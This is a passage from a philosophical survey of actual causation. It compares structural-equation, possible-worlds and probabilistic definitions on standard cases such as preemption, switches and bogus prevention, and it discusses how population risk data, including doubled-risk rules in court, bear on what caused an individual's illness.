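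Beckers also tests whether verdicts stay consistent when a story changes slightly. Suppose that in the original loaded-gun case B also fires, so that two bullets hit the prisoner. If B decided independently, A's loading is a cause under the updated definition and part of a cause under the modified one. If B fired because C did, A's loading is not a cause or part of one under either definition, even though the gun A loaded did the same damage. Under strong sufficiency, the loading is a cause if and only if B fires.

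### Removing information about the effect

Holger Andreas and Mario Günther argue that definitions like Hitchcock's and the HP definitions have a problem that can't be solved by adjusting which contingencies they permit. These definitions must hold fixed that Billy's rock missed in order to count Suzy's throw as a cause. But holding fixed that the train didn't take the right-hand track makes Jill's flip of the switch a cause of its arrival. Holding facts fixed causes similar trouble in the boulder case, a special kind of double prevention in which one event both creates a threat and prompts the response to it.

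Their own analysis starts by removing information. We keep the equations but forget enough of what happened that the model no longer determines whether the effect e occurs. Then c is a cause of e if and only if:

- c and e both occurred;
- for some way of forgetting, adding c settles that e occurs, and this remains so if we restore any of the actual facts by intervention; and
- for no way of forgetting does adding the absence of c settle that e occurs.

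In the bottle case, we can forget everything and then add Suzy's throw. Her rock hits and the bottle shatters, and this doesn't change when we restore the fact that Billy's rock missed, so her throw is a cause. If we add Billy's throw instead, the bottle also shatters, since one rock or the other will hit it. But once we restore the fact that his rock missed, whether the bottle shatters is open again, so his throw is not a cause. When either lightning or a match could have burned the forest, each is a cause, and so are the two together. In the railway case, the train arrives whichever track it takes, so we can't forget enough to leave its arrival open, and flipping the switch is not a cause.

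Defenders of the HP definitions can answer that the model is at fault. With a single variable for the train's position (left, right or neither), the flip isn't a cause under any of the three definitions. Others have objected that the model is unrealistic because a train also needs a clear track. Andreas and Günther accept this objection, and their third condition is meant to deal with it. If we know only that the right-hand track is clear, we don't know whether the train arrives, because Jill might send it left onto a blocked track. If we also know that she doesn't flip the switch, we know that the train arrives, so the third condition excludes the flip as a cause.

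The same realism causes a problem in the assassin example, because the first assassin's gun has to work, just as the left-hand track has to be clear. The dictator dies if she fires and her gun works, or if she doesn't fire and her partner is ready. The train arrives if Jill flips the switch and the left track is clear, or if she doesn't flip it and the right track is clear. These equations have the same form. If we know only that the partner is ready, we can't tell whether the dictator dies, but if we add that the first assassin doesn't fire, it follows that the dictator dies. The third condition therefore rules out her shot as a cause too. So the analysis distinguishes switches from preemption only if we leave these details out of at least one of the stories.

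### Taking events away

In 2007 Hall proposed a definition that can treat the two stories differently. Each variable has a default value, which it takes when nothing special is happening. A reduction of a situation is a variant in which every variable has either its actual value or its default. We construct one by changing variables that the model takes as given and solving the equations again. According to Beckers and Vennekens, Hall's definition counts c as a cause of e if e depends on c in the actual situation, or in some reduction where c and e still occur.

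If we remove Billy's throw, the shattering depends on Suzy's. Removing Suzy's throw instead makes Billy's rock hit the bottle, which is neither what happened nor the default, so this variant is not a reduction and Billy's throw isn't a cause. We may also remove the partner's readiness to shoot, and the dictator's death then depends on the first assassin. But a clear track is both the actual and the default state of a railway, so no reduction has a blocked track, and flipping the switch is not a cause.

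The definition also handles bogus prevention, at least if survival counts as an effect. The coffee contained no poison, which is the default, so no reduction contains poison and the antidote is not a cause. The definition also handles the case of the two bodyguards who staged a poisoning, which adding a variable for neutralisation could not fix. The victim would have been safe without the antidote whether or not the second bodyguard was waiting to add poison, so no reduction makes survival depend on the antidote.

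The results now depend on the defaults, so the definition sometimes gives the wrong result. Suppose a cook puts out a kitchen fire with an extinguisher, seconds before the sprinklers would have done it. If working sprinklers are the default in that building, as clear tracks are on a railway, no reduction removes them, and the definition wrongly implies that the cook didn't cause the fire to go out. It also wrongly counts the sergeant as a cause, because there is a reduction in which the major says nothing. Blanchard and Schaffer have argued more generally that theories with defaults still face counterexamples and are open to new ones.

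Hall's definition has another advantage, which bears on his complaint that enriching a model should not change what caused what. In the boulder example, Hitchcock added a variable for whether the boulder is a metre from the hiker's head. By the modified HP definition, the fall is a cause of survival when the model includes this variable but not otherwise. Hall's definition gives the same answer either way, because the fall is the only thing we could change from outside, and a reduction has to keep it. More generally, inserting an intermediate variable into an accurate model can exclude some reductions but never create any, so it can remove a cause, as the variable for Billy's rock does, but can't add one.

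J. Dmitri Gallow's theory, which Hitchcock (2021) lists among the attempts to refine Pearl's definition, aims at complete stability. Whether it counts one event as a cause of another does not change when we remove an inessential variable from the model. Gallow suggests that a cause transmits deviant behaviour to its effect, which is close to Hall's use of defaults. According to Andreas and Günther, the theory also gets preemption, overdetermination, switches and double prevention right without testing for dependence under contingencies. It still has to distinguish essential from inessential variables. The variable for Billy's rock must be essential, since without it nothing in the model distinguishes his throw from Suzy's.

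The table compares four definitions on models already described. The railway model has a separate variable for each track.

| Candidate cause | Modified HP | Beckers's strong sufficiency | Andreas and Günther's removal of information | Hall's reductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Billy's late throw | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
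| A match, when lightning was also enough | Part of a cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Flipping the switch | Cause | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| The antidote, with no poison | Part of a cause | Cause | Cause | Not a cause |

Hall's definition is the only one in the table that matches the common verdicts in every case. It is also the only one that uses information beyond the equations and the actual values, and any definition needs such information to treat the match and the antidote differently.

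### Back to possible worlds

Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, keep the modified HP definition but remove the causal models. Their version works in any framework that says which counterfactuals are true, including Lewis's possible worlds. A is a cause of B if and only if:

- AC1′: A and B are both true;
- AC2′: there is a true statement C, from some permitted set, such that if A were false and C were still true, B would be false; and
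- AC3′: no strictly weaker statement than A satisfies AC2′.

The third clause, like AC3, excludes irrelevant extras. Put simply, a cause is a but-for cause given some other fact. For Suzy's throw, that fact is that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle.

Halpern and Pass prove that their definition agrees with the modified HP definition in causal models if C can only specify the values of certain variables. They prove a similar result for possible worlds that fit a model's equations, but there C must also be allowed to specify that the cause had either its actual value or one particular alternative.

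Halpern and Pass use the example of a bomb to show why this addition matters. Bob is in a room with a ticking bomb, which he could defuse by entering a secret 100-digit code. He runs away and the bomb explodes. By the HP definition, his running away was a cause, since he could have prevented the explosion by entering the right code. On Lewis's approach, we ask what Bob would have done in the closest world where he stayed. If he didn't know the code, he would presumably have entered the wrong one, so his running away made no difference. Adding "Bob either ran away or entered the right code" to C restores the HP answer. Halpern and Pass find the answer without this sentence more reasonable for a 100-digit code, and the HP answer more reasonable for a one-digit code.

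The permitted set can't include everything. For example, at least one of the two rocks didn't hit the bottle. If we may hold that fact fixed in the rock-throwing model, we can suppose that neither rock hit, and Billy's throw becomes a cause. With no restriction on "or", anything true would cause anything else that is true, a problem Yablo had addressed by excluding unnatural facts. The new definition makes the restriction explicit but doesn't determine which restriction is correct.

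The approach also lets us allow or forbid backtracking by choosing what to hold fixed in C, whereas Lewis needed a special similarity ordering to exclude it. Suppose the closest world where Billy doesn't throw is one where neither child does. Then the bottle survives, and his throw counts as a cause. If C includes the context, which settles that Suzy throws, his throw no longer counts as a cause. Halpern and Pass consider this choice useful because people do sometimes reason from a changed event to a changed past. The definition can also handle causes that involve "or", other counterfactuals, or beliefs, such as Alice's belief that a vaccine works.

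This brings the HP approach closer to Lewis's than its use of equations makes it seem. Lewis could have kept his possible worlds and handled the case of Suzy and Billy by adding a fact to the supposition, without chains, quasi-dependence or influence. To reduce causation to something non-causal, he would also have needed a non-causal reason for permitting some facts and not others, and a similarity ordering that Elga's egg example does not undermine.

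### Can a few stories settle a definition?

Glymour, Danks and colleagues (2010), in *Actual causation*, doubt that this way of working can succeed at all, though they don't deny that a correct account of token causation might exist. As Dyrkolbotn quotes them, philosophers proceed by "induction from intuitions about an infinitesimal fraction of the possible examples and counterexamples". They compare this method with the folk tale of stone soup, in which a wanderer boils a stone in water and villagers improve the soup by adding other ingredients.

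The arithmetic supports them. An effect with two possible causes, each either present or absent, can have any of 16 different equations. With five possible causes, as in the ranch vote, there are 2³² possible equations, more than four billion. Most of the famous stories have two or three possible causes. Glymour and colleagues also see no reason to treat philosophers' verdicts on such cases as authoritative, and they say that too little psychological research had tested whether the theories describe what people think. Later experiments have partly filled that gap, but they too have mostly used small, familiar structures.

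One reply is to start from principles. Beckers agrees that there are too many examples and even more intuitions, and developed the twelve definitions in an attempt to avoid relying on them. But choosing among the twelve still required examples. Billy's throw eliminated one candidate, and the railway switch counted heavily against another. Dyrkolbotn proposes, as a general constraint on theories, that we should regard a possible cause as preempted only if we have independent evidence that it was. Jane's half dose would then not count as preempted, since nothing suggests that Julie's poison stopped it from working. But people who think Jane's half dose made no contribution will presumably reject the constraint for that reason, so this approach also depends on intuitions.

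Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, goes further and gives up paradigm cases as the starting point. Beckers bases the new definition on the purpose of token causal claims, which he takes to be helping people communicate and learn a causal model efficiently. This standard is more independent, because a definition could fit the paradigm cases well and still fail to serve that purpose. It is also more open to dispute from the start, because Hitchcock and Knobe think the purpose is to find the best place to intervene, and courts use the same claims to assign liability.

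Another response is to give up the search for a single definition. The philosopher Enno Fischer distinguishes three concepts of token causation: total, path-changing and contributing. Roughly, a total cause makes a difference to whether the effect occurs, a path-changing cause makes a difference to how it comes about, and a contributing cause plays a part along one route even if other routes cancel its influence. Jill's flip changed the train's path without making a difference to its arrival, which would explain why people can be inclined both to call it a cause and to deny that it was one. Fischer also argues that someone deciding what to do is better off with all three concepts than with one. That argument is important because a pluralist could otherwise answer any counterexample by adding another concept.

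Urbaniak and colleagues keep one concept of causation but replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score, which depends on the weight given to the contingencies that reveal the effect's dependence on the cause. Suppose someone drops a lit match next to a fuel pump and starts a fire. In another story, the match falls far from the pump but sets alight a passing squirrel, which runs to the petrol station and starts the fire there. A test that requires only one suitable contingency gives the same verdict in both stories, but a weighted score can make the match much less of a cause in the second.

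Pluralism and scores help more with cases where people are unsure than with cases where they aren't, such as Billy's rock or an antidote to poison that isn't there. A pluralist still has to say exactly what each concept requires, and it is hard to see how anyone could check those definitions without testing them on cases like these.

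## Can probabilities or general causal facts settle what caused a single event?

Nearly every definition so far assumes deterministic laws. Lewis set chance aside in 1973 to avoid disputed questions about probability. He returned to it in Postscript B of *Postscripts to "Causation"*, where he observed that people who think most events had some chance of not happening still make ordinary causal claims. He thought a theory of causation shouldn't imply that all these people are wrong.

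### Causes that only raise a chance

If e would have had no chance at all without c, the 1973 definition already counts c as a cause. Lewis's amendment covers effects that might have happened anyway. It adds that e causally depends on a distinct event c if:

- c and e both occur;
- immediately after c, e has some chance x of occurring; and
- if c had not occurred, the chance of e at that time would have been very much less than x.

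Causation is still a chain of such steps.

The chance x needn't be high. Suppose someone connects a bomb to a randomizer set to a low probability of detonation, and the bomb goes off. Connecting it caused the explosion, since an explosion would have been far less likely still without it. Improbable events must therefore be able to have causes; otherwise, setting the randomizer low enough would make it impossible to cause an explosion. For the same reason, "very much less" has to mean less by a large factor, so that a drop from 1% to 0.1% counts as much as a drop from 100% to 10%.

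Many probabilistic theories instead compare conditional probabilities, to see whether e is more probable given c than given c's absence. But a storm is more probable given that the barometer has dropped, even though the drop doesn't cause the storm. Lewis asks what the chance of a storm would have been if the barometer hadn't dropped, and his ban on backtracking keeps the weather the same. The probability of e given c's absence is also undefined when c was certain to happen, so a theory built on conditional probabilities can't be applied to a deterministic world. Lewis wanted one theory that would work whether or not the laws are deterministic.

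### Chances that point to the wrong event

A cause can lower the chance of its effect. In Lewis's example, a reliable system is running and will very probably produce some result. Someone throws a switch that turns it off and starts an unreliable system, which happens to work. Throwing the switch causes the result even though it makes the result less likely. Lewis's account handles this case with a chain of dependence. Throwing the switch makes a later stage of the unreliable system much more likely, and because the reliable system is off by then, the result would be very unlikely without that stage.

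An event can also raise the chance of something it doesn't cause, and appealing to chains doesn't solve this problem. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and each rock has an independent 0.7 chance of breaking it. The chance that the bottle breaks is then 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. Suzy's rock hits and shatters the bottle, while Billy's misses. Billy's throw raised the chance of a shattering from 0.7 to 0.91, but it didn't cause the shattering.

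Lewis could answer that 0.7 is not very much less than 0.91. But suppose Suzy has only a 1% chance of hitting, and she hits while Billy misses. Billy's throw still raised the chance of the shattering from 1% to about 70%, so by Lewis's definition it was a cause of the shattering.

Fenton-Glynn (2016), in *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition of 'Actual Cause'*, gives one example of both failures. Two gangsters, Corleone and Barzini, each order a gunman to kill a police chief. Corleone's man, Sonny, gets there first. He has a 0.9 chance of shooting if ordered to, and a 0.5 chance of killing the chief if he shoots. Barzini's man, Turk, gets an opportunity only if Sonny doesn't shoot. Turk then has a 0.9 chance of shooting, and a 0.9 chance of killing the chief if he shoots.

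| Orders given | Chance that the chief dies |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.531 |
| Only Barzini's | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| Only Corleone's | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |

In fact, Corleone and Barzini both give their orders, and Sonny kills the chief. Corleone's order causes the death, even though it lowers the chance of death from 0.81 to 0.531 by putting a worse gunman first. Barzini's order raises that chance from 0.45 to 0.531 but does not cause the death.

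### Is there always a fact about what would have happened?

Lewis discussed a different objection to his amendment. Suppose e had an 88% chance with c and would have had a 3% chance without it. Some philosophers would say that c is only probably a cause. On their view, there is a 97% probability that e would not have happened without c, in which case c caused e, and a 3% probability that e would have happened anyway, in which case c did not cause it.

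Lewis replied that this assumes a hidden fact about which kind of case it is. If it would have been a matter of chance whether e happened without c, then it is neither true that e would have happened nor true that it wouldn't have. He thought that saving a small intuition was not nearly enough reason to posit such hidden facts.

That reply doesn't help him with Billy. Billy's rock visibly missed, so we don't need a hidden fact to see that his throw wasn't a cause. The reply fits better where no intermediate events distinguish the possibilities. Fenton-Glynn mentions an unstable atom that someone bombards with neutrons, making it more likely to decay within a certain time. It decays, but it might have done so without the bombardment. If nothing in the atom's history marks the decay as spontaneous or induced, it seems reasonable simply to call the bombardment a cause. An account of chancy causation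 should therefore use the intermediate events where there are any.

### Holding the misses fixed

Fenton-Glynn does this by putting chances into the Halpern–Pearl definition. As before, Z contains the variables that carry the cause's influence and W the rest. The definition keeps the requirement that cause and effect both occur, and a version of the minimality requirement. The middle condition holds if, for some such division and some values x′ and w:

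- (a) with W set to w, the effect φ has a higher chance if an intervention sets X to its actual value x than if it sets X to x′; and
- (b) with W set to w, setting X to x still gives φ a higher chance than setting X to x′ does, even when we combine X = x with the actual values of any variables in Z.

In the case of the two 0.7 throws, we can show that Suzy's throw is a cause by holding fixed that Billy's rock missed. The chance of shattering is then 0.7 with her throw and 0 without it. Restoring the fact that her rock hit raises the 0.7 to 1, so both clauses hold.

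Billy's throw passes (a), since 0.91 is greater than 0.7. It fails (b), because when we restore the fact that his rock missed, the chance of a shattering falls to 0.7, the same as without his throw. Supposing that Suzy didn't throw doesn't help, because restoring Billy's miss would then leave no chance of a shattering. Barzini's order fails in the same way, because Turk never fired.

*Actual Causation by Probabilistic Active Paths*, by Twardy and Korb, had already extended the structural-equation approach to chance. It uses "soft" interventions, which give a variable a probability distribution instead of a fixed value. Fenton-Glynn agrees that their account handles the gangster example correctly but gives other cases where it fails as a definition of actual cause. His own clause (b) follows the form of the original Halpern–Pearl definition, so it also counts loading a gun that nobody fired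 as a cause. He says he could adopt the later correction if it proves necessary.

Some causal questions about chances have no single answer. Suppose a patient has a 0.1 chance of recovering with no medicine, 0.9 with one dose and 0.5 with two. The doctor gives two doses and the patient recovers. Fenton-Glynn thinks we hesitate to say whether the two doses caused the recovery because the question doesn't specify an alternative to giving two doses. Giving two doses rather than none caused the recovery. Giving two rather than one did not, and the patient recovered despite it. His definition gives both answers if we require x′ to be the alternative in question.

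### Equations that leave the outcome open

Causal models can also represent chance without probabilities. Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, lets a structural equation give a set of possible values instead of a single one. If Suzy throws, her rock may hit or miss. Standard models need extra variables, such as the wind or a slip of the hand, to determine the outcome. They therefore imply that a patient who went untreated and did not recover either definitely would have recovered with treatment or definitely would not have. Beckers sees no reason to assume this, and his models allow that the patient might or might not have recovered with treatment. This is compatible with determinism, because the world might be deterministic even if no manageable list of variables has stable equations that determine the outcome.

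His models keep whatever actually happened unless the supposition changes something it depended on. This alone settles the case of the two 0.7 throws. Billy threw and missed. If we suppose that Suzy didn't throw, nothing that affected Billy's rock is different, so it still misses and the bottle survives. If we suppose that Billy didn't throw, Suzy's rock still hits. The shattering therefore depends on her throw and not on his. A later version of *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023) suggests that such counterfactuals may be closer to Lewis's than the paper's own, because they depart from the actual world only to make the supposition true.

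This isn't enough when Billy's rock is a late backup, because his rock would have hit the bottle without Suzy's throw. Beckers therefore defines an actual cause as an event on which the effect depends in some "structural simplification" of the model. This means removing an arrow and letting the variable it pointed to take any value that the missing information could have produced. If we remove the arrow from Billy's hit to the shattering, the bottle shatters if Suzy's rock hits but might survive if it doesn't, so her throw is a cause. The remaining permitted simplifications all disconnect Billy's throw from the bottle, so his throw isn't a cause.

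The weak point of the definition is the word "might". Suppose a treatment reduces a patient's chance of recovery from 90% to 10%, and she recovers. Without the treatment she might not have recovered, so the definition counts it as a cause. Most people would say she recovered in spite of it. Beckers plans a version with probabilities, where the difference between 10% and 90% would presumably matter. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) makes the more practical objection that it is unclear how to represent actions and change over time in Beckers's models, and points to a logic of actions as the better framework.

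These repairs all rely on facts about the particular case, such as whose rock missed. The chance of a shattering just after the throws is the same whichever rock goes on to hit, so that chance alone can't settle what broke the bottle.

### Are type claims about anything more than their instances?

If the chances in a single case don't settle what caused an event, general causal facts may seem even less likely to do so. How much they can help depends on how type claims relate to token claims, which philosophers disagree about.

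One view is that type claims are generalisations over token ones. This view needs only one causal relation, and it explains why nobody would accept that smoking causes cancer if no smoker's cancer had ever been due to smoking. But it is unclear which generalisation a type claim expresses. Besides the three readings of "C-events cause E-events", Lewis noticed a puzzle about "only". Taken literally, "only viruses cause colds" means that any event that causes a cold involves a virus, which is false if a handshake can cause one. People always take it to mean that every cold has a virus among its causes. Lewis attributed such puzzles to English idiom.

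A more serious difficulty is that a type claim can be true without any instances. Swallowing a gram of some new compound may cause death even though nobody has ever swallowed any. In that case, no swallowing has caused a death. "Every swallowing has caused a death" is true only because there have been no swallowings, and "every swallowing has caused immortality" is true for the same reason. Type claims could instead generalise over possible cases as well, so that the claim means swallowing the compound *would* cause death. But then something, presumably the laws of nature, has to make the claim about possible cases true, and the type claim is no longer a summary of what particular events have caused.

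Some claims that sound general are about one large event. When historians say that a depression caused a wave of bankruptcies, they mean a particular depression. Lewis thought it was hard to know what would have happened without the whole depression, but easier to see that a given firm would have survived if some part of it had not happened. He called this piecemeal causation.

### Two relations, and the golfer's ball

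Elliott Sober and Ellery Eells held that type and token causation are different relations and that neither is a summary of the other. On Eells's account, one type of event is a positive causal factor for another within a population if it raises the other's probability in every relevant set of background conditions. Token causation depends on how the probability of the particular effect changes over time.

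Suppose a golfer's ball hits a tree and rebounds into the hole. Hitting a tree lowers the probability of a hole-in-one, so this type of event is a negative factor for one. But consider this particular ball's chance of going in. It is small when the ball leaves the club and smaller as the ball veers towards the tree. It jumps when the ball comes off the trunk in line with the hole, and it stays high until the ball drops. The same collision can therefore be a token cause of the hole-in-one and an instance of a type that tends to prevent one, without contradiction.

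If the laws are deterministic and the description is full enough, one can always reply that collisions at exactly that angle and speed do produce holes-in-one. But such a type may have only one instance, and then the general claim is hardly easier to establish than the token claim.

Tracking the effect's chance over time, at least in this simple form, has the same problem with Billy as Lewis's amendment. The chance of a shattering jumps when Billy throws, and it need not fall later if Suzy's rock is by then clearly on target. Changes in the total chance don't show which rock is responsible for that chance.

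The separation also makes it puzzling why doctors treat a trial on thousands of strangers as evidence about one patient. Sober answered with a connecting principle. If the supposed cause and effect both occurred, a stronger type relation in a population gives more support to the token claim about a member of that population. This seems right for someone who knows nothing else about the case, but it would mislead someone who saw the ball hit the tree.

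### General knowledge as an input

Halpern and Pearl's definition derives token causes from type knowledge and the facts of the case. Those facts may be unusual, so a token verdict can go against the usual pattern.

The equations, however, have to be true of this case. A general equation for golf balls and trees won't show that this ball went in because of the tree, since we also need to know how this shot would have gone without the tree. Delbianco, Tohmé and Bodanza (2026) raise a related statistical problem in *From Type to Token*. The Halpern–Pearl definition starts from a complete model of the individual case, including its context, and does not explain how to obtain that model from population data. If people differ enough in how they respond, an equation fitted to all of them may describe none of them.

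Structural equations relate variables, and claims about variables may not be type claims. In the example of the doctor, recovery clearly depends on the dose. But "the dose causes recovery" is neither true nor false until we say which dose and compared with what, whereas "smoking causes cancer" already specifies which value goes with which effect. This is some reason to put relations between variables, which much of science studies, in a third category alongside type and token causation. But a variable such as dose has a value only for a particular patient on a particular occasion, so the supposed third relation may just summarise what happens, or would happen, to patients. Daniel Hausman concluded in 2005 that causal relations hold between tokens, and that type causal claims generalise about them.

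Hausman's conclusion is attractive because it avoids positing extra causal relations, though the example of the untried compound shows that the generalisations must cover more than actual cases. The choice between these views matters less than it may seem to someone trying to find out what caused a particular event, because on all of them the type claim alone does not settle the answer.

### What a population can show about one person

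Suppose that 3% of people exposed to some chemical get a disease within ten years, compared with 1% of unexposed people. Suppose also that there is no confounding, meaning that the two groups would have had the same rates given the same exposure. Among 10,000 exposed people there will be about 300 cases, compared with about 100 if they had not been exposed. So we can know that the chemical caused some of these cases without knowing which ones.

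Jin Tian and Judea Pearl asked in 2000 what such data imply about one of the 300. They studied the probability of necessity, which is the probability that a person who was exposed and became ill would not have become ill without the exposure. If p₁ is the risk with exposure and p₀ the risk without it, and there is no confounding, the probability of necessity is

- at least (p₁ − p₀)/p₁, or 0 if that is negative; and
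- at most (1 − p₀)/p₁, or 1 if that is smaller.

Here the lower limit is (0.03 − 0.01)/0.03, or two thirds, and the upper limit is 1. Only 100 of the 10,000 would have become ill without the chemical, so at most 100 of the 300 patients would have been ill anyway. At least 200 of the 300 therefore became ill because of the exposure, which gives the lower limit of two thirds.

The probability could be higher because the chemical may also protect some people. The table divides the 10,000 people by what would happen to each with and without exposure, under three assumptions.

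| Assumption | Ill either way | Ill only if exposed | Ill only if unexposed | Never ill | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chemical protects nobody | 100 | 200 | 0 | 9,700 | 2/3 |
| The two outcomes are independent | 3 | 297 | 97 | 9,603 | 99% |
| The chemical protects everyone who would otherwise be ill | 0 | 300 | 100 | 9,600 | 100% |

Every row gives 300 cases with exposure and 100 without it. Even a perfect experiment on millions of people could not show which row is correct, because nobody is both exposed and unexposed. The answer is exactly two thirds only if the assumption in the top row, which statisticians call monotonicity, holds. This assumption is plausible for some poisons but much less so for most medicines.

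The philosophers who objected to Lewis relied on an assumption like the one in the middle row. They inferred from a 3% chance of e without c that there was a 97% probability that e would not have happened without c. This follows if e's happening with c tells us nothing about whether e would have happened without it. On the assumption in the top row, the probability would be (0.88 − 0.03)/0.88, or about 96.6%. The difference is trivial in their example, but here the two answers are two thirds and 99%.

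*Counterfactual Spaces* treats this as a choice that a modeller has to state. Its mathematics allows any degree of sharing between the actual and the imagined world, from complete independence to a perfect match. The paper also distinguishes three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is how probable it is that a student who skipped a revision class and failed would have passed if someone had made her attend. The second is how probable it is that a student passes if she attends and fails if she doesn't. The third, the probability of necessity, concerns someone who was exposed and became ill.

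### Doubled risks in court

A plaintiff in an American civil case usually has to show that the defendant's product more likely than not caused the illness. The lower limit (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ exceeds one half exactly when exposure more than doubles the risk. Some courts have therefore asked whether the relative risk is greater than 2, a practice that Green and colleagues discuss in their guide for judges. The figures above give a relative risk of 3, so the plaintiff would meet the standard.

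Sander Greenland and James Robins objected in the late 1980s that the formula counts only the extra cases. Exposure may also bring on a disease that would have come later. Suppose the chemical protects nobody, but the 100 people who would have been ill anyway become ill five years sooner because of it. They still fall ill within the ten years, so the figures don't change. But the chemical has contributed to all 300 cases. With risks of 1.5% and 1%, the formula gives only one third and the plaintiff would lose, although the chemical might have hastened every case.

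This is a strong objection to requiring at least a doubled risk, since the formula gives no upper limit on how many illnesses the exposure contributed to. It is a much weaker objection to the opposite inference, that a more than doubled risk is enough if there is no confounding and nothing else is known about the plaintiff. In practice, a court usually does know more, such as the plaintiff's age or decades of work with asbestos, and the figures for people like that may be quite different.

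Greenland and Robins's hastened cases are also a medical version of Suzy's throw, which broke the bottle a tenth of a second before Billy's rock would have. Under Paul's amendment to Lewis's analysis, anything that hastens an effect is a cause of it, so the chemical is a cause of all 300 illnesses.

### Why an individual effect is not an actual cause

The probability of necessity is the probability that the exposure was a but-for cause, so even knowing it exactly wouldn't settle whether the exposure was an actual cause. In the deterministic story of Suzy and Billy, the probability that the bottle would have survived without Suzy's throw is zero, but her throw broke it. Similarly, smoking may have caused a patient's tumour when asbestos was about to produce one just like it. The probability of necessity for the smoking is then low, even though the smoking caused the tumour. Finding the actual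 cause requires evidence about what happened in this patient's lungs, which the risks for smokers in general don't provide.

Much recent statistical work tries to estimate effects on individuals instead of average effects. Delbianco and colleagues define the individual causal effect for a person q as Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is q's outcome with the treatment and Y(0) is q's outcome without it. We only ever see one of these outcomes, so they accept that we have to use other people's outcomes to estimate the effect. But they regard the population as "epistemic scaffolding" and the effect as a fact about q alone.

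To choose comparisons, they represent the causal mechanisms as a Petri net, a diagram in which markers move from place to place as steps occur. Each marker keeps its identity and history. Two people can validly be compared only if the same parts of the net can become active for both. A statistical method called conformal prediction then gives a range that contains the individual effect with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The guarantee also requires people with the same mechanism to have outcomes from the same distribution, so the method still relies on an assumption about a population, though a smaller and better chosen one.

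Delbianco and colleagues distinguish individual effects from actual causation in the Halpern–Pearl sense, which they describe as a yes-or-no judgment. An individual effect also has a size, such as two more years of life.

Preemption shows that an event can cause an outcome even when its individual effect on that outcome is zero. In the case Lewis considered in 1961, a patient receives two drugs, and the first deactivates the second and cures him. He would have recovered without the first drug, so its individual effect on his recovery is zero, even though it cured him. A hospital deciding whether to leave out the first drug next time, while still giving the second, should rely on this zero effect, but it should not infer that the first drug did nothing for this patient.
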